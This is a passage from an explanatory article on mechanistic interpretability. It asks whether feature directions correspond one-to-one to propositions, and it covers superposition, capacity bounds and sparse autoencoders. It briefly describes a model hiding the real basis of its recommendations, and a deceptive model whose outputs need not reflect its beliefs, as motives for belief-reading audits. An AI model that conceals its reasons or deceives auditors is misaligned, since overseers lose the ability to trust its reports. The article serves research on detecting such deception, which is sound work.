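# Do feature directions in neural networks correspond one-to-one to represented propositions?

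## What a one-to-one match would require

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. Training sets the weights, the fixed numbers (billions of them in a large model) that govern this arithmetic, but no programmer decides what the lists stand for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what they stand for, have found that many properties of an input, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, show up as directions in the space of these lists.

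People who want to know what a language model believes would like to read its beliefs off its feature directions. This would be simplest if beliefs and directions matched one to one. A belief has a content that is true or false, such as the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. In a one-to-one match, every direction would stand for exactly one such proposition, and every proposition the model represents would have its own direction. A complete list of the directions and their meanings would then include every proposition the model represents. Whether real networks come close to this is largely a matter for experiment, but the claim combines several requirements, and an experiment that tests one may not test the others.

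### Activation vectors and directions

Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting list of numbers called its embedding. An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input at one position in the text. It may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

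Each layer has two parts. An attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of the ordinary kind, then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites what it finds. Each adds its result to the vector already there, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. Writing h₀ for the embedding, and aₖ and mₖ for what the attention block and the MLP of layer k add, the stream after three layers is

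h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃),

if one leaves out a rescaling step. Information that one layer adds therefore stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding the opposite.

The individual entries in the stream have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no good answer to what the seventeenth number, for example, stands for, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed vector in the same space, usually of length one. To measure how far an activation vector points along a direction, one projects the first onto the second by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

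In a toy network whose activation vectors have three entries, d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is a direction. One input text produces the vector (2, 1, 5), whose projection onto d is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2. A second text produces (−4, 3, 5), whose projection is −2.4 + 2.4 + 0 = 0, even though none of its entries is near zero. An intervention that adds 3d, or (1.8, 2.4, 0), to the first vector gives (3.8, 3.4, 5) and raises the projection from 2 to 5. If d is the direction for Italy, the first text should have something to do with Italy, the second should not, and the intervention should push the model towards writing about Italy.

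The idea that networks represent things in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it in terms of both the measurement and the intervention. They regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since other experiments have found contents that no single direction captures.

### Two senses of "feature"

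Researchers usually call the things they find "features", but they use the word inconsistently. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers. In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which makes a feature a piece of the network. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues wrote of neurons (a network's single units) "responding to a single feature", such as the colour red or a dog's snout, which makes it a property of the input. Each paper also uses the word in the other sense. Writers who mean something inside the network also disagree about what that is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and components of circuits among the things called features.

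Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, draw on the philosophical distinction between the vehicle of a representation, the internal item that does the representing, and its content, the external condition that it represents. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) makes a similar distinction in technical work, using "feature" for a pattern in the input, "feature vector" for the direction that encodes it, and "feature activation" for a number that measures how strongly the pattern is present. On that usage, a feature is a property that the network tracks, and a feature direction is the vector that seems to carry it. Asking whether the two match one to one requires separate terms for them.

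### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers divides the interpretation of internal representations into two projects that look for different kinds of content. Conceptual interpretability looks for the concepts a system uses, such as "cat", "plus" or "election". Propositional interpretability looks for the propositions it represents and its attitudes to them.

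A proposition is what a sentence expresses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), the English "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. On one standard view, propositions are structures made of concepts, so "Greg lives in Italy" consists of "Greg", "lives in" and "Italy". The whole proposition is true or false, unlike the concept "Italy" on its own.

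Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to tell which proposition it represents. Even if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Finding that a concept of negation is also active would not settle the matter unless one knew what it negated. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish having concepts from grasping facts. They compare feature directions with human concepts, and treat grasping a fact, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, as a further achievement that requires the model to connect one feature with another.

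An attitude is the stance that a system takes to a proposition. As Williams and colleagues observe, believing that the house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire. One can also suppose a proposition for the sake of argument, hope that it is true, fear it, or give it a probability of one in four. To believe something is to regard it as true, which typically disposes the believer to act accordingly. Some philosophers doubt that a machine can believe anything, but the vocabulary can be used without settling that dispute. Chalmers allows for "generalized" attitudes that require no mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees while aiming at 70.

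Beliefs also differ in whether they are in use. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this a standing belief and calls an active one occurrent. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, activations would encode the active beliefs and weights the standing ones. A direction in activation space can therefore reveal at most what the model is representing on the current input, and finding the facts stored in its weights requires a separate search. Some beliefs may not be stored at all. Most people have never considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, yet would deny it at once, presumably because the answer follows easily from other things they believe.

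### The five conditions

The idea that each belief has its own separate state predates today's neural networks. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, found it in everyday talk about minds. They called it propositional modularity, which holds that beliefs are functionally discrete states that have meanings and cause behaviour and other beliefs. Their example is Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They argued that if certain neural-network models of memory were right, beliefs in this everyday sense would not exist. Some early computer models of memory, called semantic networks, did store propositions separately by design. Each proposition had its own node, linked to its concepts, and deleting the node removed only that memory. Replacing the nodes with directions gives something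 close to the one-to-one claim, which has five conditions.

*Single content* is the condition that a direction carries the same single content on every input. Barez and colleagues describe how a neuron can fail an equivalent test: two distinct concepts each activate it strongly, and changing its activity alters the behaviour associated with both. The same finding about a direction would count against single content. Weak activity on related contents would count against it less. The Golden Gate Bridge direction in the model Claude 3 Sonnet may respond weakly to similar bridges, but Beckmann and Queloz accept it as specific because it reaches its greatest strength only for the Golden Gate. Applying the condition therefore requires judging where weak activity ends and a second content begins.

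A content might also have several carriers, which *Single direction* rules out. Two different directions in the same layer that both track one content, and both change behaviour accordingly, would count against this condition, as would a content that lies along a curve. Evidence in favour is harder to get, because finding one direction that works does not exclude others. For example, Barez and colleagues note that researchers can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests with one direction, but that this does not show that the direction is the only representation of refusal, or the whole of it. Human memory may not meet the condition either, since on some theories described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person can hold redundant copies of one belief in different fragments of memory. Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has a single correct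 breakdown into parts. If it has several, the number of directions for a content may depend on which breakdown the researcher chose.

*Propositional content* requires that what the direction represents be true or false. A direction for "Italy" that passed every test so far would fail this one. It could pass if we read its activity as "this text is about Italy", and some theories of representation encourage such readings. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, an organism represents a proposition if some part of it has the function of entering a certain state only when the proposition is true. The magnets inside certain marine bacteria then represent the direction of oxygen-poor water. On this reading, almost any detector has propositional content, but the proposition is about the text the model is processing, which is very different from a claim like "Greg lives in Italy". A direction whose activity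 and effects stay the same whichever claim the text makes about Italy would be evidence that the condition is not met.

*Coverage* is numerically the most demanding of the five because every proposition that the model represents must have its own direction. With 1,000 names, 200 countries and the relation "lives in", a model has 1,201 concepts and can form 200,000 propositions. These numbers alone don't refute coverage, since a layer can hold more directions than it has dimensions if the directions overlap slightly. An older objection, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, concerns structure. Anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi, and people can form an indefinite number of thoughts they have never had before. Thoughts made of parts that recombine would easily explain both facts, which are puzzling if each thought is a new and unrelated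 state. It would count against coverage if researchers could decode a proposition from the way concept directions combine, and that proposition shaped the model's answers, but no further direction stood for it. Propositions that merely follow from others should not count as failures. Someone who believes p arguably believes "p or q" for every q, as Chalmers notes, and no finite system could store that list.

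The last condition, *attitude*, is that activity along the direction indicates that the model takes the proposition as true. It fails if the direction is just as active when the proposition occurs in a novel, in a supposition or among the model's goals. Philosophers speak figuratively of a "belief box" that holds the representations a thinker takes as true. A representation outside the box can have the same content as one inside, and its role in inference and action determines whether it is in the box. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They hold that a representation can meet these requirements to different degrees. If so, the question of whether a direction meets the attitude condition may not have a yes-or-no answer.

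### Why the match matters for reading beliefs

There are ways to find out what people believe without examining their brains. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a bet. If someone can choose between getting a dollar if P is true and getting a dollar if Q is true, their choice shows which they think is likelier. A language model cannot collect the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about it. Asking a model for its reasons is also unreliable. In their example, a model that interviews job candidates and recommends some of them could rely on race or gender but justify its recommendations in other terms, and only examining its internal process would reveal this. Lie detection also requires comparing what a model outputs with what it believes.

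A one-to-one match would reduce that comparison to looking things up. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes, and gives example entries from a game of chess: the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. With a one-to-one match, a table of directions and their current strengths would supply at least the judgements. Without one, the errors depend on which condition fails. An auditor who watches only one direction for "this is a test" can miss the belief if a second direction also carries it. If coverage fails, the table will omit some beliefs. A failure of attitude could be the most dangerous, because the auditor might not be able to tell whether an entry for "a war has broken out" records something the model believes or something it wants.

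A model could have beliefs even if all five conditions failed. Some philosophers identify belief with a pattern of dispositions to behave, whatever the internal mechanism, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) applies a behavioural approach to language models. A single latent state inferred from behaviour was enough to reconstruct the most capable models' responses to 16 different prompts, with scores above 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probabilities these models output in words were also fairly good measures of the latent belief. These results are a reason to say that the models have beliefs, at least in such settings. They are less useful to an auditor who suspects deception, because the auditor can't assume that a deceptive model's outputs reflect its beliefs.

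## How a layer holds more features than it has dimensions

In a layer whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries, at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another. If every feature needed one of these, the layer would have too few directions for the 200,000 propositions of the form "Greg lives in Italy", and coverage would fail. If directions can overlap slightly, the layer can hold far more features, but each is read with some error. This error depends mainly on how many features are active at the same time.

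### Activations as sums

An equation makes the linear representation hypothesis precise. Suppose that a layer tracks m features, and that feature i has strength zᵢ on a given input, with 0 meaning that it is absent. According to the hypothesis, the activation vector is the sum

f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where a₁, a₂ and so on are fixed vectors, one for each feature. The short form is f = Az, where A is a matrix with these vectors as its columns and z is the list of strengths. The strengths may depend on the text in complicated ways. Only the last step, from strengths to activations, has to be a simple sum.

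The equation describes how a network writes features into its activations, but later layers also have to read them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat these as separate assumptions, which other researchers had often run together. They call aᵢ the feature's representation vector, and they call the vector that reads the feature its probe vector, bᵢ. Projecting the activation vector onto bᵢ gives

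bᵢ·f = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all other features j.

If bᵢ·aᵢ equals 1, the first term is the strength of feature i. The remaining terms are interference, and only active features contribute to them because zⱼ is 0 for the others.

A network with no more features than dimensions can avoid interference by making its feature directions perpendicular. With more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, which is called superposition. For superposition, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires that a single decoder can recover each feature's strength to a stated accuracy. Any number of vectors can fit in a space, but they store nothing useful if no decoder can distinguish them.

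### The toy model

The idea goes back to studies of word embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh, according to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026). Elhage, Hume and colleagues were the first to demonstrate it clearly in a neural network, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so they made up data whose features they knew. Each input x is a list of feature strengths. A strength is 0 with some fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.

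The network compresses this list into a shorter one, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild the original. Its output is

ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. The columns of W are the feature directions, so W plays the part of A and x the part of z. Multiplying by Wᵀ projects h onto each of these same directions, which means that here every feature's representation vector is also its probe vector. The bias b is a constant that the network adds to each readout. Training adjusts W and b to make the squared error small, and it counts errors on important features more heavily.

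In one experiment, a network had five dimensions in which to represent 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were active on every input, the network gave the five most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other 15. As the researchers made the features sparser, the network began to represent more than five by letting their directions overlap. The less important features began to overlap first, and the most important ones last. Without the ReLU, the network represented only the top five at every level of sparsity.

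The smallest case has two features and one dimension, so h is a single number. If the directions are +1 and −1, then h = x₁ − x₂. The network recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both values are correct as long as at most one feature is active. When both are active at full strength, h is 0, so both recovered values are 0, as if neither feature were present.

Shi and colleagues work out when storing more features than a layer has dimensions reduces error. Let each of two features be 0 or 1, and active with probability p independently of the other. A network that stores the first feature and ignores the second has an average squared error of p. A network that stores both has an error of 2p², because it makes errors only when both features are active. At p = 0.05 the errors are 0.05 and 0.005, and storing both is better whenever p is below one half.

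The ReLU is essential to this. The best purely linear readout of h explains only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

A feature's importance also affects how the network stores it. Elhage and colleagues varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times the first's, and the network switched abruptly between dropping the second feature, storing both features in the dimension, and using the dimension for the second alone.

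### Five features in two dimensions

The trained network had two dimensions for five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, and it arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart. For vectors of length one, the overlap (the projection of one onto the other) is 0.309 between neighbours and −0.809 between features 144° apart.

In an idealised version, a single feature at full strength should give a readout of 1 for itself and 0 for its neighbours. If L is the squared length of the vectors and b is the bias, then L + b = 1 and 0.309L + b = 0, so L = 1.447 and b = −0.447. The trained networks similarly learned a slightly negative bias, which cuts off small positive interference, and vectors longer than 1, which compensate for the bias.

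The readouts for several inputs follow by arithmetic. Features 1 and 3 are 144° apart, with feature 2 between them.

| Active features | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at full strength | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 at half strength | 0.276 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

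The network reconstructs a single feature exactly when it is at full strength, but the negative bias shrinks weaker ones. It reconstructs pairs incorrectly. When features 1 and 3 are active together, each pushes the other's readout below zero (1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171), which the ReLU turns into 0, so the network misses both. They also raise the readout of feature 2 to 0.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 0.447, so the network detects feature 2 even though it is absent. When all five features are active, their vectors cancel, and no decoder could distinguish the result from an empty input.

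Superposition therefore depends on sparsity. If each of the five features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the rest, two or more are active together on only 2.3% of inputs. If each is active on half of inputs, that figure rises to 81%, and the pentagon is nearly useless.

Interference also makes it harder to test whether a direction has a single content. Some inputs that activate direction 2 contain features 1 and 3 but not feature 2. The direction still has one content and the readout is noisy, but an investigator could easily conclude that it has a second content. Comparing strengths may help, since the false readings here are weaker than a true reading at full strength, but a weak true reading would look the same as a false one.

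### How many features fit

In a space of thousands of dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost perpendicular, so the space can hold an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, unlike a two-dimensional space. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions, d, a layer needs if it has m features and at most k of them are active on any input, and the answer depends on how the features are read.

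The option that needs fewer dimensions comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. About k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough if the decoder may be nonlinear. Such a decoder uses A to find, among all the lists of strengths that would produce the observed activation vector, the one whose entries have the smallest total size. For a suitable A, this recovers every strength exactly. However, the decoder has to solve a new optimisation problem for each input, whereas a neuron in the next layer can only take a projection and apply a simple function to it.

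About k²·log m dimensions are enough to store m features, with k active at once, if a fixed projection has to read each feature to within an error ε. Garg and colleagues also prove that nearly that many are necessary, at least (k²/log k)·log(m/k). Both formulas leave out constant factors that depend on ε. Because m appears only inside a logarithm, doubling the dimensions while k stays fixed roughly squares the number of features that fit. Doubling k, however, requires about four times as many dimensions.

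The proof that k²·log m dimensions suffice uses random vectors. It gives each feature a vector whose d entries are +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by coin flips, so every vector has length 1. The overlap between two of these vectors is an average of d coin flips, so the chance that it exceeds a small number μ shrinks exponentially as d grows. There are about m²/2 pairs of features, and once d is a few times (log m)/μ², probably no pair overlaps by more than μ. Reading a feature with its own vector then gives its true strength plus at most k interfering terms, none larger than μ, so the error is below kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the error below ε, and d then grows as k²·log m/ε².

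The lower bound is harder to prove. Garg and colleagues consider the matrix of all products bᵢ·aⱼ, which record how strongly each probe responds to each feature. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank (roughly, the number of independent rows) cannot exceed d. Showing that a large set of vectors in a small space must contain many overlapping pairs would not be enough, because the probe vectors may differ from the representation vectors, and overlap between two representation vectors does no harm if the probes avoid it.

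Noga Alon proved that a table with 1s on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that at least one probe responds that strongly to 2k different features. At least k of these responses have the same sign. An input that activates k of those features at full strength shifts the probe's readout by more than ε, which contradicts the assumption that every readout was accurate.

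Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe doesn't change the lower bound much. Garg and colleagues prove almost the same bound for features that are either present or absent, even if each probe only has to tell the two apart with a threshold. In the one-dimensional example, the ReLU removed the errors on inputs with a single active feature, but the lower bound concerns the worst combination of k features, where a ReLU helps little.

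### Worst cases and typical cases

These guarantees are demanding because they hold for every possible combination of k features. With 100 active features and an allowed error of 0.1, the random construction requires overlaps below 0.1/100 = 0.001. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. To get overlaps down to 0.001 for a million features, the formula in the proof requires about 55 million dimensions, even though a million would be enough to give every feature its own dimension.

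Errors are usually much smaller than the worst case because the interference terms are both positive and negative and mostly cancel. A hundred random terms of size 0.016 add up to about √100 × 0.016 = 0.16, compared with 1.6 if they all had the same sign. An error of 0.16 exceeds the target of 0.1, but it would rarely cause a feature at full strength to be confused with an absent one. With a million readouts, however, some errors will be much larger, and the largest will be around 0.8 if the errors follow a bell curve.

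Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turns this reasoning into a theorem. For any given set of k active features, random directions allow all m readouts to be accurate with high probability once d reaches about k·log m. The square on k disappears because the theorem no longer requires one arrangement of directions to work for every set at once. If there is no other noise, the condition is

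d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ),

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. In simulations with up to 24 active features and 4,096 features in all, a closely related formula predicted the failure rates well where failures were rare.

By the formula, separate directions for propositions would take up little room, so lack of room is a poor argument against coverage. With 20 features active at once, an error of up to 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the 1,201 concepts in the example of names and countries need about 2,000 dimensions. Adding a direction for each of the 200,000 propositions raises this to about 2,800, which still fits in a layer of 4,096. (The worst-case construction would need about 78,000.) The comparison slightly understates the extra dimensions needed, because a text that activated the proposition as well as the concepts would have more features active.

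The assumption that feature directions are random is less safe. Vompa notes that features which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, and that this helps a decoder when they do. An unusual combination such as "Christmas in July" is harder to decode. Such a network would do well on ordinary text and make its errors on rare combinations, where an auditor might most want an accurate reading.

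The theorems show that good arrangements exist, but a trained network may not learn one. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, one group of features received vectors of appreciable length and the rest received vectors of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Wider networks represented more features until, at a critical width, every feature had a vector. The critical width grows as k·log(m/k), with k now the average number of active features, which is the same formula as in compressed sensing. Even below this width, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

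When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the frequent ones took up more space and the rare ones were the last to get vectors. "Greg lives in Italy" can never be more frequent than "Italy" if every text that expresses the proposition also mentions the country, and it will normally be far rarer. If language models behave like this toy model, those short of space should drop directions for propositions long before directions for common concepts. However, Guo and colleagues did not test their results on other architectures, and their features were nearly independent of one another, unlike propositions and their constituent concepts.

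Storing a feature is also easier than computing it. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit on networks that must output a chosen list of combinations of the form "A and B". The number of dimensions needed to store the answers grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. If a network of fixed depth and numerical precision can be set to compute any such list, its width must grow at least as the square root of that length.

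### Writing a feature and reading it

The five-feature network used the same vector to write and read each feature, but a network can use different vectors for writing and reading. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". In two dimensions, suppose the representation vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.8, 0.6) for "happy", which overlap heavily. A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 1 then produces the activation vector (2.8, 0.6).

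Projecting this onto the representation vector for "cat" gives 2.8, which is too high because 0.8 of it comes from "happy". The probe vector (1, −1.333) is at right angles to the vector for "happy", so it gives 2.8 − 0.8 = 2, the correct value. Likewise, the probe (0, 1.667) gives the correct value of 1 for "happy". Each probe points in a different direction from its feature's representation vector.

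Their Proposition 9 takes this to an extreme. It uses nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, with one vector cᵢ for each feature and two extra vectors, p and q. Feature i has the representation vector cᵢ + 3p and the probe vector cᵢ + 3q. Every representation vector consists mostly of p, so any two have a cosine of about 0.9, an angle of only 26°. The probe vectors are just as similar to one another because they consist mostly of q. But p and q are nearly perpendicular, so a feature's representation vector and probe vector have a cosine of about 0.1, an angle of 84°. The readouts still work because (cᵢ + 3q)·(cⱼ + 3p) equals cᵢ·cⱼ plus terms close to 0. This sum is about 1 when i = j and about 0 otherwise. The number of dimensions still grows only as k²·log m, though with a larger constant.

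Such arrangements need long vectors. Garg and colleagues show in Proposition 11 that if all the representation and probe vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readout errors are small, each feature's representation vector must nearly coincide with its probe vector, and different features must have nearly perpendicular directions. The lengths of a real network's vectors therefore affect how odd its geometry can be. Proposition 9 shows only that the extreme case is possible, which is no reason to expect it in a trained model.

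Still, it makes "the direction of a feature" ambiguous. The phrase can mean the vector one adds to change the feature or the vector one projects onto to measure it. In the small example, adding the representation vector for "cat" to the activations raises the "cat" readout by 1 and doesn't change the "happy" readout. Adding the probe vector for "cat" raises the "cat" readout by 2.8 but lowers the "happy" readout by 2.2. A researcher who trained a probe and then steered with it could see the "happy" readout fall and wrongly conclude that the direction represented both "cat" and "happy".

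The single-direction condition therefore needs a small amendment. A content with one representation vector and a different probe vector still has a single carrier for the purpose of reading beliefs, so having these two vectors should not count against the condition. A second representation vector for the same content would count against it. Similarity between directions is also less informative than it looks. Under Proposition 9, the representation vectors for "Italy" and "algebra" could be almost parallel even though the contents are unrelated.

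### Evidence from trained language models

Toy networks use superposition, but Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis for large language models, where the evidence is mostly indirect.

The idea of superposition first became popular because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would explain this, but it can also have other causes. If a network represents two features with perpendicular directions at 45° to its neurons, each neuron will respond to both features even though their directions don't overlap. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which the random starting point of training caused neurons to respond to several features, even though the network had enough dimensions for all of them. Human judgement of what a neuron responds to is also unreliable. When Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the texts that most strongly activated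 random directions, they found coherent patterns about as often as for real neurons.

Counting features gives a more direct argument. Researchers have extracted millions of feature directions from Claude 3 Sonnet with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a long list of directions from activation vectors. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) argues that the features must be in superposition because the model has far fewer dimensions than this. The conclusion follows if the listed directions are the model's own features, but the count is much weaker evidence if the method splits one feature into several or produces directions the model does not use. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) shows that the right list is unique under certain assumptions, but this result does not establish that real models satisfy them.

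Token embeddings avoid this difficulty because their number is known. A typical vocabulary has between 30,000 and 130,000 tokens, and the vectors have between 768 and 8,192 entries, so the embeddings cannot all be perpendicular. Guha measured the cosines between token embeddings in dozens of open models and found two groups. In one, mostly larger models, the cosines cluster tightly around 0, with a longer tail for related tokens such as "cat" and "cats". In the other, the average cosine is well above 0, typically between 0.1 and 0.9, and Guha concludes that these models do not use superposition in their embeddings.

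Neither finding is decisive. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the embeddings in the first group may have been nearly perpendicular before training and stayed that way. The high average cosine in the second group could come from a component shared by all the embeddings, and Proposition 9 shows that features can remain readable despite such a component. Tokens are also the model's inputs, and, as Guha says, it is a hypothesis that the result extends to features inside the model.

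A third line of evidence comes from how models improve with size. If a network represents all its features and their directions overlap at random, the average squared overlap is about 1/d, where d is the layer's width, and the toy model's loss (its average error) falls in the same proportion. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that four families of open language models match this prediction. Their loss fell in inverse proportion to width to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1. But the analysis treated tokens as the features and measured overlaps only in the part of the model that turns final activations into next-token predictions, not in the middle layers, where one would look for beliefs.

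Guo and colleagues also cite Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow networks to imitate a larger language model. When the networks were narrower than a critical width, their loss stopped falling at a certain level, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to discarded features. The critical width followed the same k·log(m/k) formula as in the toy model.

Together, these results make it likely that language models hold more features than they have dimensions. This is also what we would expect, since models can write about many different things, few of which come up in any one passage. It is much less certain how many features they hold and how accurately later layers read them. Linear probes may be unable to read some features. Vompa notes that transformers can decode features nonlinearly over several layers, so a model could pack its features too densely for any single projection to read.

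A model need not use every feature that can be read from it. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues that a linear probe can read every combination "A and B" of the input features from suitable random, untrained one-layer networks. An investigator could therefore find a direction for "Greg and Italy", or for any other pair of input features, in a network that has learned nothing.

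The capacity bounds also don't depend on what the features represent. Garg and colleagues define a feature as any function that assigns a number to each text, such as whether the text is a question or is about dogs. Relabeling a feature from "Italy" to "Greg lives in Italy" would leave every bound unchanged, as long as the number of active features stayed the same. A layer may well have room for 200,000 propositions, but its capacity doesn't show what its directions represent.

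## Whether the feature directions found in a model are unique

A layer may have room for far more directions than it has dimensions, but researchers still have to find the ones the model uses. The single-direction condition is hard to test if equally good searches of the same layer find different sets of directions.

Each layer's coordinate axes are one candidate list of feature directions. One could rotate the axes without changing the model's behaviour, but training might still give them some meaning. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* by comparing 12 language models on the same 627 sentences. They paired each unit in one model with the unit in another whose responses correlated best with its own, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. When they rotated one model's axes at random, which preserves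 all distances between activation vectors, the average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25. The drop was small, but it occurred in every pair of models. The best rotation they could find gave much higher correlations than the original axes. Training therefore favours the axes slightly, but too weakly for them to serve as a list of features. Researchers have mostly looked for a better list with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

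### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on activation vectors from a language model. It has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes a strength for each entry in a long list of latents:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ).

Here x is the activation vector, eᵢ is the encoder vector of latent i, and cᵢ is a constant. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild x by adding up a decoder vector dᵢ for each latent, scaled by its strength, and a constant vector b:

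x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all these vectors and constants to minimise the loss

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the latents, which pushes most strengths to 0 on any one input, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty includes the lengths |dᵢ| because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the vectors. A popular variant called TopK has no penalty and instead keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to 0.

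If the linear representation hypothesis is true and training succeeds, the SAE's decoder vectors estimate the model's representation vectors, and its encoder vectors act as probe vectors. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. They interpret each latent after training, usually by reading the texts on which it is most active.

The loss used to train an SAE affects which feature directions it finds. Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents "blue" along (1, 0) and "square" along (0, 1), and a text about a blue square produces the vector (3, 4). An SAE can rebuild this vector exactly with a "blue" latent at strength 3 and a "square" latent at strength 4, or with a single "blue square" latent in the direction (0.6, 0.8) at strength 5. The total strength is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so a penalty on total strength favours the combined latent. In a TopK SAE with k = 2,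 the loss on this input is the same either way, and which solution the SAE learns could depend on its random initialisation.

The best-known use of the method dates from May 2024, when researchers at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes three SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, all trained on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many latents responded to the same content in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

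The number of features is less clear. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE were never active, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million active latents. The count grew with the size of the SAE, so it depended partly on the sizes the researchers chose.

### Longer lists and finer features

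A longer list might only add features that the shorter one missed, in which case the shorter list would be incomplete but otherwise correct. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no entry breaks down into others).

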